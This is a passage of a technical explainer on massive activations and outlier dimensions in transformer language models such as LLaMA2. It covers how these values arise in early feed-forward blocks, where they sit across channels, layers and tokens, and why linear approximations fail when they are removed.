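# Massive activations and outlier dimensions in transformers: why changing a few values breaks the model, and what this means for local linear models

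## Background: the residual stream, normalization and linear approximation

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, holds tens of thousands of numbers partway through processing a short sentence. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that setting four of those numbers to zero in LLaMA2-7B destroys the model's predictions, while zeroing four ordinary ones does no harm.

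The four numbers are thousands of times larger than their neighbours and are usually called massive activations. They matter to anyone who studies a model through linear approximations, which replace a complicated part of the network with a matrix. Such a matrix may predict the effect of slightly changing the numbers very well and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing one of them. A few parts of the architecture explain why.

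### The residual stream

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 entries for LLaMA2-7B). The language model then looks up a vector for each token. In LLaMA2-7B, this vector has 4,096 coordinates, called channels. Ten tokens therefore give about 40,000 numbers, which explains the "tens of thousands" above.

The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Attention blocks, which move information between tokens, alternate with feed-forward blocks, which work on each token separately. One of each makes a layer, and LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers. Every block changes the vector $h$ at a token in the same way:

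$$h_{\text{next}} = h + F(\text{norm}(h))$$

Here $\text{norm}$ rescales the vector to a standard size and $F$ is whatever the block computes. (An attention block also uses the vectors at earlier tokens, which this notation hides.) The block's result does not replace $h$; the model adds it to $h$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and they describe blocks as reading from it and writing to it. Written out over $n$ blocks, the total is

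$$h_{n} = h_0 + \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} F_j(\text{norm}(h_j))$$

where $h_0$ is the vector from the lookup table. Nothing in this sum decays. If an early block adds 2,000 to some channel, the 2,000 stays there until later blocks add enough of the opposite sign to cancel it.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer with normalization after the addition, so every block ended by rescaling the residual stream itself. Most current models instead normalize only the copy of the stream that enters each block, which is called pre-norm. Values in the stream can then grow very large, because normalization never scales the stream itself back down.

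Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that one could rotate all the vectors, rotate every matrix that touches them to match, and get the same model. Although the architecture allows this, trained models in practice put their largest values on a handful of particular channels, so the individual coordinates are worth looking at when studying massive activations.

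After the last block, the model normalizes the residual stream once more and multiplies the result by a final matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

### Normalization

Most current models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. For a vector with $d$ channels,

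$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\text{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2}$$

where $g_i$ is a learned scale for channel $i$. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the channels, then divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and usually adds a learned bias $b_i$ as well:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i - \mu}{\sigma} + b_i$$

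Apart from LayerNorm's bias, LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same output if and only if the mean across channels is zero. Multiplying every channel by the same positive number changes neither output. Adding the same constant to every channel changes RMSNorm's output but not LayerNorm's. Zhang and Sennrich guessed that this invariance to added constants was unnecessary. Their experiments supported the guess, with RMSNorm achieving comparable accuracy and cutting running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model.

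RMSNorm bounds the input to each block. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that its output always lies on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the learned scales. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) leaves the scales out of the formula because a linear map follows every RMSNorm and can absorb them. Without the scales, no channel can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude after normalization. With $d = 4{,}096$ channels, the limit is 64, however large the value in the residual stream.

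But all channels share the same denominator, so one channel can affect all the others. For example, RMSNorm leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged because its root mean square is 1. If the first channel rises to 1,000, the root mean square becomes about 500 and the normalized vector is roughly (2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002). The last three channels have not changed in the stream, but the next block receives them at a five-hundredth of their former size.

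### Attention and the feed-forward block

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalized vector at every token by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ for that token. The head's output at token $i$ is a weighted sum of values:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}$$

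The weight on token $j$ depends on how well its key matches the query at token $i$, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. A final matrix maps the outputs of all the heads back to the width of the residual stream. Language models restrict the sum to the current token and those before it, so that no position can use the text it must predict. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, with weight 1, in every head of every layer.

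The fraction on the right is again a softmax, which sharpens differences between scores. Scores of 4, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018. The weights must also sum to one, so a head cannot assign zero weight to every token, even when no earlier token is relevant.

The feed-forward block has no such mixing. In the 2017 design it was two matrices with a simple nonlinearity between them, the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Most recent models use a gated version named SwiGLU, from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. For a normalized input $x$,

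$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\right), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. With equal parameter counts, Shazeer measured a loss on held-out text of 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.677 for the ReLU version (lower is better). Shazeer does not explain the improvement. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026).

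The block multiplies the SiLU of the gate by the up-projection. SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the identity for strongly positive ones; for example, SiLU(5) is 4.97 and SiLU(10) is 9.9995. If the gate and the up-projection both equal 5 for some entry, the product is about 25. If both equal 10, it is about 100. In this regime the block's output grows with the square of its input, which a purely linear block's output cannot do.

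### Measuring damage

To find out whether a model depends on some number, researchers change the number, let the model run on, and see how much worse its predictions become. The standard yardstick is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, as in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*:

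$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of $k$ corresponds to choosing evenly among $k$ tokens. On WikiText, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, the intact LLaMA2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47, or a cross-entropy of 1.70. Guessing uniformly over its 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, or a cross-entropy of 10.4. A broken model can do worse than uniform guessing if it puts high probability on the wrong tokens. Because perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, each added unit of cross-entropy multiplies perplexity by about 2.7, which makes damage look more dramatic.

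One can instead compare the altered model's output with the intact model's and ignore the correct answer. Li and Janson (2024) do this in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* because they are interested in what a component contributes to the model's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct.

Removing part of a network means replacing its output with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, while mean ablation uses the average over many inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value to the model. If a component never outputs anything near zero in normal use, zero ablation gives later blocks an input unlike any from training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that, with zero ablation, pruned models had to keep more components to maintain good performance.

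Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can hurt a model. The replacement can delete information about the input that later computation needs, or it can "spoof" that computation by supplying a value that points to a different input or is inconsistent with the rest of the network. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant that did the least damage when it replaced a component's output. Since no constant carries information about the input, any damage beyond that minimum must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences where it has to name the right one of two people. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% of the damage that zero did and 33.0% of the damage that the mean did, so most of the component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from spoofing.

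Those figures are for whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks in one small model, so they do not apply directly to single numbers. The distinction still applies, and it is especially clear for a number that stays near 2,500 on every input. Mean ablation barely changes such a number, while zero ablation changes it by about 2,500. If mean ablation is harmless and zero ablation breaks the model, then the number's small variations carry little information, but the later blocks rely heavily on its level. Neither test measures how the model responds to a slight change, which requires derivatives.

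### Jacobians and local linear models

Let $F$ now stand for any smooth function of a residual stream vector: a block together with its normalization, or ten layers in a row. The Jacobian $J$ of $F$ at $h$ is the matrix of its derivatives. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes as input channel $j$ changes. For a change $d$ that is small enough,

$$F(h + d) \approx F(h) + J\,d$$

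This is the first-order approximation, which extends the tangent-line approximation of a curve to many dimensions. Between two vectors of 4,096 channels, the Jacobian $J$ has almost 17 million entries. For a residual update, $J$ is the identity matrix plus the derivative of the block, because the update adds the block's output to $h$. The Jacobian of several layers is the product of the layers' individual Jacobians, each evaluated at the activations that layer receives.

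A local linear model is a linear map that approximates one or more layers near given activations. There are two main ways to get one. The first is to record many inputs $h_n$ and their outputs $F(h_n)$, then fit a matrix $A$ and a constant vector $b$ that minimize the total squared error $\sum_n \lVert F(h_n) - A h_n - b \rVert^2$. The second is to take the Jacobian at a single input. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) use the second method in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They treat each layer as a time step and compute exact Jacobians at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. They distinguish these from the fitted maps and simplified Jacobians of earlier work.

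A fitted linear map and the Jacobian can differ a lot even for the same layer. The fitted map depends on how the activations in its data are spread out, and may not match the layer's slope at any one of them. The Jacobian is exactly the layer's slope at one input, but it doesn't show how fast the slope changes away from that input. Li and Janson make this objection to gradient-based measures of importance, which they say are inherently local even when averaged over many inputs.

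People who use linear models of a network typically want to predict what happens when they delete a value, add a vector to steer the model's behaviour, or swap in an activation from another sentence. These changes are finite rather than infinitesimal, so a local linear model is useful for this only if its error stays small for changes of that size. Researchers can test this by making the change in the real network and comparing the result with the linear model's prediction.

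The one-variable function $f(h) = 1000/h$, which just divides by a size, shows how inaccurate a linear approximation can be. At $h = 1000$, $f$ equals 1 and its slope is $-0.001$, so the linear estimate after a change $d$ is $1 - 0.001\,d$.

| Change $d$ | New $h$ | True $f$ | Linear estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 990 | 1.0101 | 1.01 | 0.0001 |
| −100 | 900 | 1.111 | 1.1 | 0.011 |
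| −500 | 500 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| −990 | 10 | 100 | 1.99 | 98 |

A change of 1% gives an error in the fourth decimal place. Increasing the change to 99% multiplies the error by nearly a million. At $h = 0$ the linear estimate is 2, but the true function has no finite value. RMSNorm is somewhat less fragile because the other channels normally keep its denominator above zero. But when one channel supplies nearly all of that denominator, removing it has much the same effect.

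## Where the extreme values sit and how large they are

Researchers have used "outlier" for at least three things in transformers: channels with unusually large parameters or values, channels that cause trouble when a model's numbers are stored in few bits, and single huge values like the four in LLaMA2-7B. These overlap in some models but not others, so a finding about one kind may not hold for another.

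### Outlier dimensions, outlier features and massive activations

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for outliers among model parameters, mainly in BERT, an older transformer that fills in masked words. BERT applies LayerNorm after each addition, so LayerNorm's learned scale and bias directly shape the vector that each layer passes on. They counted a channel as an outlier dimension if its scale and bias were both at least three standard deviations from their averages in at least half the layers. BERT-base has two such channels out of 768, numbers 308 and 381, and up to 95% of the tokens in WikiText had abnormally large values there. For RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, they lowered the threshold to two standard deviations.

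In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each channel contributed to the cosine similarity between the vectors of random token pairs, meaning the cosine of the angle between them. In the last layer of XLNet, another early language model, channel 667 had an average value of 180.0 over all tokens, while the other channels averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. One layer earlier, a single channel accounted for 99.6% of the average similarity. They named such channels rogue dimensions.

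In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) wanted to run large models with 8-bit integers. Converting numbers to a coarser format is called quantization. The simplest scheme divides the range from zero to the largest magnitude into 127 equal steps. If the largest value is 60, each step is about 0.47 wide and everything below 0.24 rounds to zero, so one large value can cause many small ones to be lost. The team counted a channel as an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions. They chose 6.0 because keeping every channel above that level in 16 bits was enough to prevent the loss of accuracy. They set the two percentages so that their smallest model would have a single outlier feature. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlying values, concentrated in only 6 channels.

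A massive activation is a single value at one token and one channel. Sun, Chen and colleagues loosely define it as a value whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the hidden state (here, all the residual stream values at one depth). LLaMA2-7B never has more than four massive activations in the short sentences they examined.

They also applied the thresholds of Dettmers and colleagues and found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of them in a channel with massive activations. This is partly because the definition requires values above 6.0 at 6% or more of tokens. In a 4,096-token text that is about 246 tokens, and LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at only two. The channels could still have qualified if their values at other tokens had often exceeded 6.0, but the measurement shows that they did not.

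The parameter-based definition overlaps with massive activations in at least one channel, 2100 of LLaMA2-13B, which has both an outlying normalization weight and a massive activation. The rogue dimensions probably overlap with massive activations too. Timkey and van Schijndel saw magnitudes up to 3,000 in GPT-2, and their rogue dimensions reacted most strongly to full stops and to the first position, where massive activations also tend to appear. Sun, Chen and colleagues give an example of an outlier dimension without massive activations. In the large version of MAE, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, channel 927 is large at every patch, but the model has no massive activations.

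| Term | What it describes | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimension (Kovaleva and colleagues) | A channel | LayerNorm scale and bias both at least 3 standard deviations out, in half the layers | 2 of 768 channels in BERT-base |
| Rogue dimension (Timkey and van Schijndel) | A channel | Dominates cosine similarity between tokens | Channel 667 in XLNet |
| Outlier feature (Dettmers and colleagues) | A channel | At least 6.0 in 25% of layers and at 6% of positions | 6 channels in a 6.7B model |
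| Massive activation (Sun, Chen and colleagues) | A single value | Above 100 and about 1,000 times the median | At most 4 values in LLaMA2-7B |

Not everyone distinguishes between the terms. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, describes massive activations as "extreme outlier features" and credits the quantization work of 2022 with first identifying them.

### Magnitudes and channels

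The first systematic measurements, from Sun, Chen and colleagues, covered models released up to early 2024. For three of them they list the largest magnitudes in one hidden state:

| Model | Channels with massive activations | Five largest magnitudes | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | 2622.0, 1547.0, 802.0, 477.3, 156.9 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | 1264.0, 781.0, 51.0, 50.5, 47.1 | 0.4 |
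| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | 7100.0, 5296.0, 1014.5, 467.8, 302.8 | 0.3 |

In LLaMA2-13B, the massive activations are clearly separate from the other values, because the second-largest value is 15 times the third. The boundary is less clear in LLaMA2-7B, where the fifth-largest value, 156.9, passes the threshold of 100 but is only about 800 times the median. The team counts only the four larger values as massive. The tenth-largest value in this model is 45.7, the hundredth is 10.6, and 99% of the hidden state lies below about 1.1. In LLaMA2-70B, some values exceed 15,000.

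In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) applied the same definition to 18 models and found massive activations in 17. The exception was OLMo 2 7B, although its predecessor, OLMo 7B, has them. Values in the Gemma 3 models exceeded 65,536, roughly the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can represent, so the team had to run these models in 32 bits. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) also report massive activations in Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3, with channels 788, 1384 and 4062 standing out in Llama 3 8B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the token with massive activations reaches hundreds or thousands of times the level of other tokens.

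A larger spike does not indicate a better or worse model. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7B model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, its largest activation was 3,818 and its perplexity was 10.1. With 200 billion tokens, the largest activation was 1,848 and the perplexity improved to 9.5.

Chance during training seems to determine which channels hold the extreme values. Kovaleva and colleagues found that two published copies of BERT-base, with the same architecture but from different sources, had outlier dimensions in different positions and with opposite signs. Further training tends to keep the extreme values in the same channels. The chat versions of the LLaMA2 and Mistral models have massive activations of about the same size and in mostly the same positions as the originals, except that the chat version of Mixtral-8x7B loses them at newline tokens. Mixtral-8x7B and the older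 Mistral-7B both have massive activations in channel 2070, which Sun, Chen and colleagues take as a hint that the developers built one from the other.

### Layers

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32, averaged over 100 texts of 4,096 tokens. In LLaMA2-13B they appear at layer 4. In both models, a single layer produces the jump in magnitude.

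Sun, Canziani and colleagues located the jump more precisely by counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. In their terms, a step-up block is an early block that adds the extreme values, and a step-down block is a late block that adds values of similar size and opposite sign. In the table, odd numbers are attention blocks and even numbers are feed-forward blocks.

| Model | Total blocks | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
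|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Llama 3 8B follows the same pattern but keeps its massive activations until the last of its 64 blocks. Every step-up block in the table is a feed-forward block. The type of block that cancels the massive activations varies more. Attention blocks contribute to the cancellation in several models, and in Qwen3 14B a single attention block does all of it.

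Each middle block typically changes the affected channels by a hundredth to a thousandth of the massive activation's size. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds similar magnitudes throughout the middle blocks and concludes that the residual connection alone maintains them. In LLaMA2-7B, 58 of the 64 blocks therefore receive a residual stream containing massive activations that one early block added.

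This rise, plateau and fall is common but not universal. In Phi-2 and the OPT models, the values build up over many layers. Owen and colleagues found several separate increases in the middle of Falcon 2 11B and an upward trend across the layers of Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma 3 models. In Gemma 7B, the values spike at the last layer, where those in most other models have already fallen. Owen and colleagues suspect that normalization explains the upward trend, because the Gemma models that show it normalize each block's output as well as its input. They did not test this by changing the normalization in those models.

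This difference affects how much an experiment removes when it edits the massive activations. Editing them just after block 4 of LLaMA2-7B removes nearly everything the model adds to those channels before the step-down block. The same edit at an early layer of Falcon 2 11B leaves the later increases in place.

### Tokens

The first token of a text almost always becomes a spike token, a token whose vector contains massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by placing each vocabulary item at the first position in seven models. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 items became spike tokens. The share was 99.77% in Llama 3 8B, 98.40% in both Qwen2.5 models and 99.93% in both Qwen3 models. The same items rarely became spike tokens at later positions, so the effect depends on position rather than on the word. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little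 training data. Their lookup vectors were still close to their random starting values, probably because training seldom updated them.

Models differ more in which later tokens spike. Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted the models they examined into three groups:

- LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2 have massive activations only at the first token.
- LLaMA2-7B and its chat version also have them at the first full stop or newline. A text with neither contains two massive activations instead of four.
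- LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 have them at the first token, at various delimiters and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of".

In LLaMA2-70B, the last group also includes some number tokens, but only in contexts such as dates and years. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can use tokens with little meaning for this purpose because overwriting them loses little information. This explanation fits poorly with the later finding by Owen and colleagues that Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models also have massive activations at tokens such as "polished", "mass" and "cold", which carry plenty of meaning.

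Results also depend on whether the text starts with a beginning-of-sequence marker, a special token that many models expect in the first position. Sun, Chen and colleagues left this marker out by default. Adding it did not move the massive activations in the two smaller LLaMA2 models, but in Mixtral-8x7B some of them shifted to the marker. Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B have massive activations only when the marker is present. Without it, Gemma 7B's perplexity on WikiText rises from 6.40 to about 311 million, so these cases don't show that a model can work well without massive activations.

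In vision transformers such as CLIP and DINOv2, massive activations appear in the same channels but on different patches from image to image.

### Variation between inputs

Sun, Chen and colleagues measured how much the values change across 100 texts. The table gives signed means and standard deviations for the two largest activations and for two ordinary positions chosen by their typical magnitude.

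| Position | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2556.8 ± 141.0 | −1277.5 ± 14.6 |
| Second-largest | −1507.0 ± 83.0 | −787.8 ± 8.0 |
| Top 1% | −0.14 ± 0.6 | 0.9 ± 0.7 |
| Median | 0.2 ± 0.3 | −0.3 ± 0.6 |

The standard deviation of the massive activations is about 5.5% of their mean in LLaMA2-7B (141 against 2,557) and about 1% in LLaMA2-13B. At the median position, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so an ordinary value may well change sign from one text to the next. In absolute terms, the massive activations still vary far more, since a standard deviation of 141 is hundreds of times larger than that of an ordinary value.

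In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest activations have almost exactly the same relative variation, as one would expect if they grew and shrank together. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list a nearly fixed ratio between the affected channels as a general property of massive activations. The ratio is also nearly fixed in the earlier figures for LLaMA2-7B, where 2622.0 divided by 1547.0 is 1.69 and 802.0 divided by 477.3 is 1.68.

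Spike tokens resemble each other more in direction than in length. Their sizes differed so much that Owen and colleagues had to compute separate averages for first tokens and later tokens. But in LLaMA2-7B, the cosine similarity between spike tokens approaches 1.0 after the step-up block, even though their vectors differed before it. Timkey and van Schijndel found a similar pattern in GPT-2 in 2021. From layer 2 to layer 11, the average similarity between two tokens at the first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. Since RMSNorm discards a vector's length, the next block receives almost identical inputs from two spike tokens that differ mainly in length.

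## How a feed-forward block creates the spike

In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 adds about 2,500 to one channel of the first token and nothing comparable to most other tokens. A feed-forward block applies the same weights at every position, so its input for the first token must already differ from its input for those other tokens. RMSNorm keeps these inputs small, so the block must also amplify them to produce a value in the thousands.

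*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) follows the beginning-of-sequence token through the early layers of Llama 3 8B and shows that the extreme values first appear in the block's intermediate vector, $\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)$, before $W_{\text{down}}$ maps it back to the residual stream. Each entry of this vector belongs to one neuron, which has its own row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, row of $W_{\text{up}}$ and column of $W_{\text{down}}$, and the column determines which channels the neuron writes to. Very few neurons matter here. Zeroing the gate and up rows of the top five ruins the model's predictions, even though those rows contain only 40,960 weights, about 0.0005% of its parameters.

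### Why the first token is different

Because the first token can attend only to itself, each head simply returns its value vector. Adding up the heads gives

$$\text{Attn}(x_1) = \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O W_V\, x_1 = W_{VO}\, x_1$$

where $x_1$ is the normalized vector of the first token. The matrix $W_{VO}$ is the same for every text. Later tokens instead receive a weighted average of several value vectors, with weights that depend on the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that this fixed map turns almost any first token towards one particular direction. They call it the trigger direction, because the step-up block strongly amplifies whatever lies along it.

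Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested whether isolation really is the cause. In LLaMA2-7B, they prevented the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it and left the attention of later tokens alone. The isolated token became an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its meaning. They then produced the same effect without changing the mask. They took the token's attention output $o$ and pushed it away from the average value vector $\mu$:

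$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

The token received more attention as $\lambda$ increased. Multiplying the whole output by the same $\lambda$ did not create a sink, so the vector has to differ more from the average, and making it longer is not enough. These tests measured attention rather than massive activations, so they are relevant to the spike only because sinks and massive activations appear together in this model.

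Averaging normally keeps later tokens close to that mean. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, work this out for an idealized case in which all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine $\alpha$ with a common axis. If a token attends to the others with weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of its attention output $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i p_i^2$$

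For the first token, the sum and the squared length are both 1. For a token that attends equally to ten positions, the sum is 0.1, so the squared length is 0.325 when $\alpha = 0.5$.

Measured lengths follow this pattern. In the first attention block of Llama 3.1 8B, without a beginning-of-sequence marker, the average output length is 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at index 64. But the first two lengths are close, and in Llama 3.2 1B they differ by only 1% (1.04 and 1.03), so length alone can hardly explain why the first token spikes and the second does not.

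Direction probably matters more, but the idealized model does not explain why first tokens share one. Averaging preserves the component along the common axis and shrinks everything else, so in the model the later tokens have the most similar directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, Peng and colleagues found that first tokens already form their own cluster before the feed-forward block of layer 2. After that block, they point in almost the same direction regardless of the text.

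Mistral-7B is an exception to the rule about first tokens. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a text without the beginning-of-sequence marker had massive activations at its first full stop and none at its first token. When the marker was added at the start, it had massive activations and the full stop no longer did. Peng and colleagues attribute this dependence on the marker to sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a limited stretch of recent text. Later tokens in a long text can't attend to the first position, so a mechanism based on position is less useful.

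Full stops and newlines can reach the trigger direction even when they are not the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the lookup vectors of these delimiters are nearly parallel to the vector of learned scales in RMSNorm. The scales stretch some channels more than others, so a vector concentrated in the most stretched channels comes out unusually long. Early attention heads then assign most of a delimiter's attention to the delimiter itself, probably because a token's vector enters both the query and the key of its score with itself, so that score grows with the square of the vector's length. The attention output is then close to $W_{VO}\,x$, as it is for a first token. The masking experiment supports this account, since isolating an ordinary token was enough to turn it into a sink. It is unclear why only the first full stop or newline spikes in LLaMA2-7B.

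### Quadratic amplification

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU leaves the gate vector of spike tokens almost unchanged in the step-up block of LLaMA2-7B, so they replaced SiLU by the identity. With $w_i^{\text{gate}}$ and $w_i^{\text{up}}$ for the two rows of neuron $i$, the block's output in channel $k$ becomes

$$F(x)_k \approx \sum_i W^{\text{down}}_{ki}\,(w_i^{\text{gate}} \cdot x)(w_i^{\text{up}} \cdot x) = x^\top U_k\, x, \qquad U_k = \sum_i W^{\text{down}}_{ki}\, w_i^{\text{gate}} (w_i^{\text{up}})^\top$$

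Each term multiplies two linear functions of $x$, so doubling $x$ quadruples the output. Because $x^\top U_k\,x$ is a single number, it equals its own transpose, $x^\top U_k^\top x$. One can therefore replace $U_k$ by the symmetric matrix $S_k = \frac{1}{2}(U_k + U_k^\top)$. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_m$ of length 1, with eigenvalues $\lambda_m$, and

$$x^\top S_k\, x = \sum_m \lambda_m\,(s_m \cdot x)^2$$

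In ordinary channels, no eigenvalue stands out. In the channels with massive activations, one is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so a single term is enough:

$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

Here $s$ is the trigger direction and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $x$. The last step uses the fact that $x$ has length $\sqrt{d}$ once the learned scales have moved into the weight matrices. (The preprint prints $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ as its final line, which drops the squares and does not follow from the line before.)

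For example, with $d = 4{,}096$ and an eigenvalue of 1, a vector in a random direction gives an output of about 1 on average. A cosine of 0.1 with the eigenvector gives 41, while a cosine of 0.8 gives 2,621, about the size of the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B. The block can therefore produce a huge value for a well-aligned token and ordinary values for the other tokens.

The large eigenvalue comes from a few neurons with unusual weights. They have very large entries in $W_{\text{down}}$ for the affected channels, and their gate and up rows are nearly parallel. If the rows are exactly parallel, the neuron's output is proportional to $(w \cdot x)^2$, which has the required form. Li and colleagues identified one such neuron in LLaMA2-7B, number 7890, whose gate and up rows are exceptionally long. The first token aligns with its gate row and also gets a large up-projection, unlike later tokens.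 The neuron's column of $W_{\text{down}}$ is close to zero in most channels but large in a few, including channel 2533, where LLaMA2-7B has massive activations.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that the affected channels share nearly the same trigger direction. The ratio between two channels $k$ and $l$ is then

$$\frac{\lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2}{\lambda_l\,(s \cdot x)^2} = \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_l}$$

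The channels must rise together, in a ratio that depends only on the weights, not the input. This fits the ratios of 1.69 and 1.68 seen in LLaMA2-7B. Each channel always takes the sign of its eigenvalue, because the square multiplying the eigenvalue cannot be negative.

Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, dispute that massive channels share a trigger direction. In a Llama model with 1.28 billion parameters, the typical absolute cosine between the trigger directions of massive channels was 0.53, compared with 0.46 for an equal number of ordinary channels. The two groups differed much more in the size of the largest eigenvalue and in how strongly it dominated the matrix.

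Their test may be too broad to show whether massive channels share a direction. It counts a channel as massive if a value there ever exceeds five times the median, rather than 1,000 times. It also averages the cosines over all layers, so it could miss a direction shared only in the step-up block. The nearly fixed ratios are hard to explain if each channel responds to its own direction. Where one neuron writes most of the spike, its channels share a direction because they all depend on the same gate and up rows.

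SwiGLU makes large spikes easy to produce, but it isn't necessary. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7B models that differed only in their feed-forward design. The largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with two matrices and a GeLU (a smooth relative of the ReLU) between them. It was 688 with a single linear layer and 637 with attention blocks only. The last two models built up their spikes gradually over many layers, while the GeLU and SwiGLU models could build most of the spike in one step.

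### Does one channel control the spike?

The derivation above assumes that SiLU barely changes the gate vector. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, by Mao and colleagues, tests this in six models by comparing the first token's gate vector before and after SiLU. If the assumption held exactly, the cosine between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1. The table also lists the input channel that, according to the paper, controls the spike in each model, and the sign its value must have.

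| Model | Cosine | Length ratio | Layer of the spike | Gating channel | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 2 | 310 | + |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 2 | 717 | + |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 | 0.62 | 2 | 894 | + |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 3 | 2 | − |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 5 | 4626 | − |
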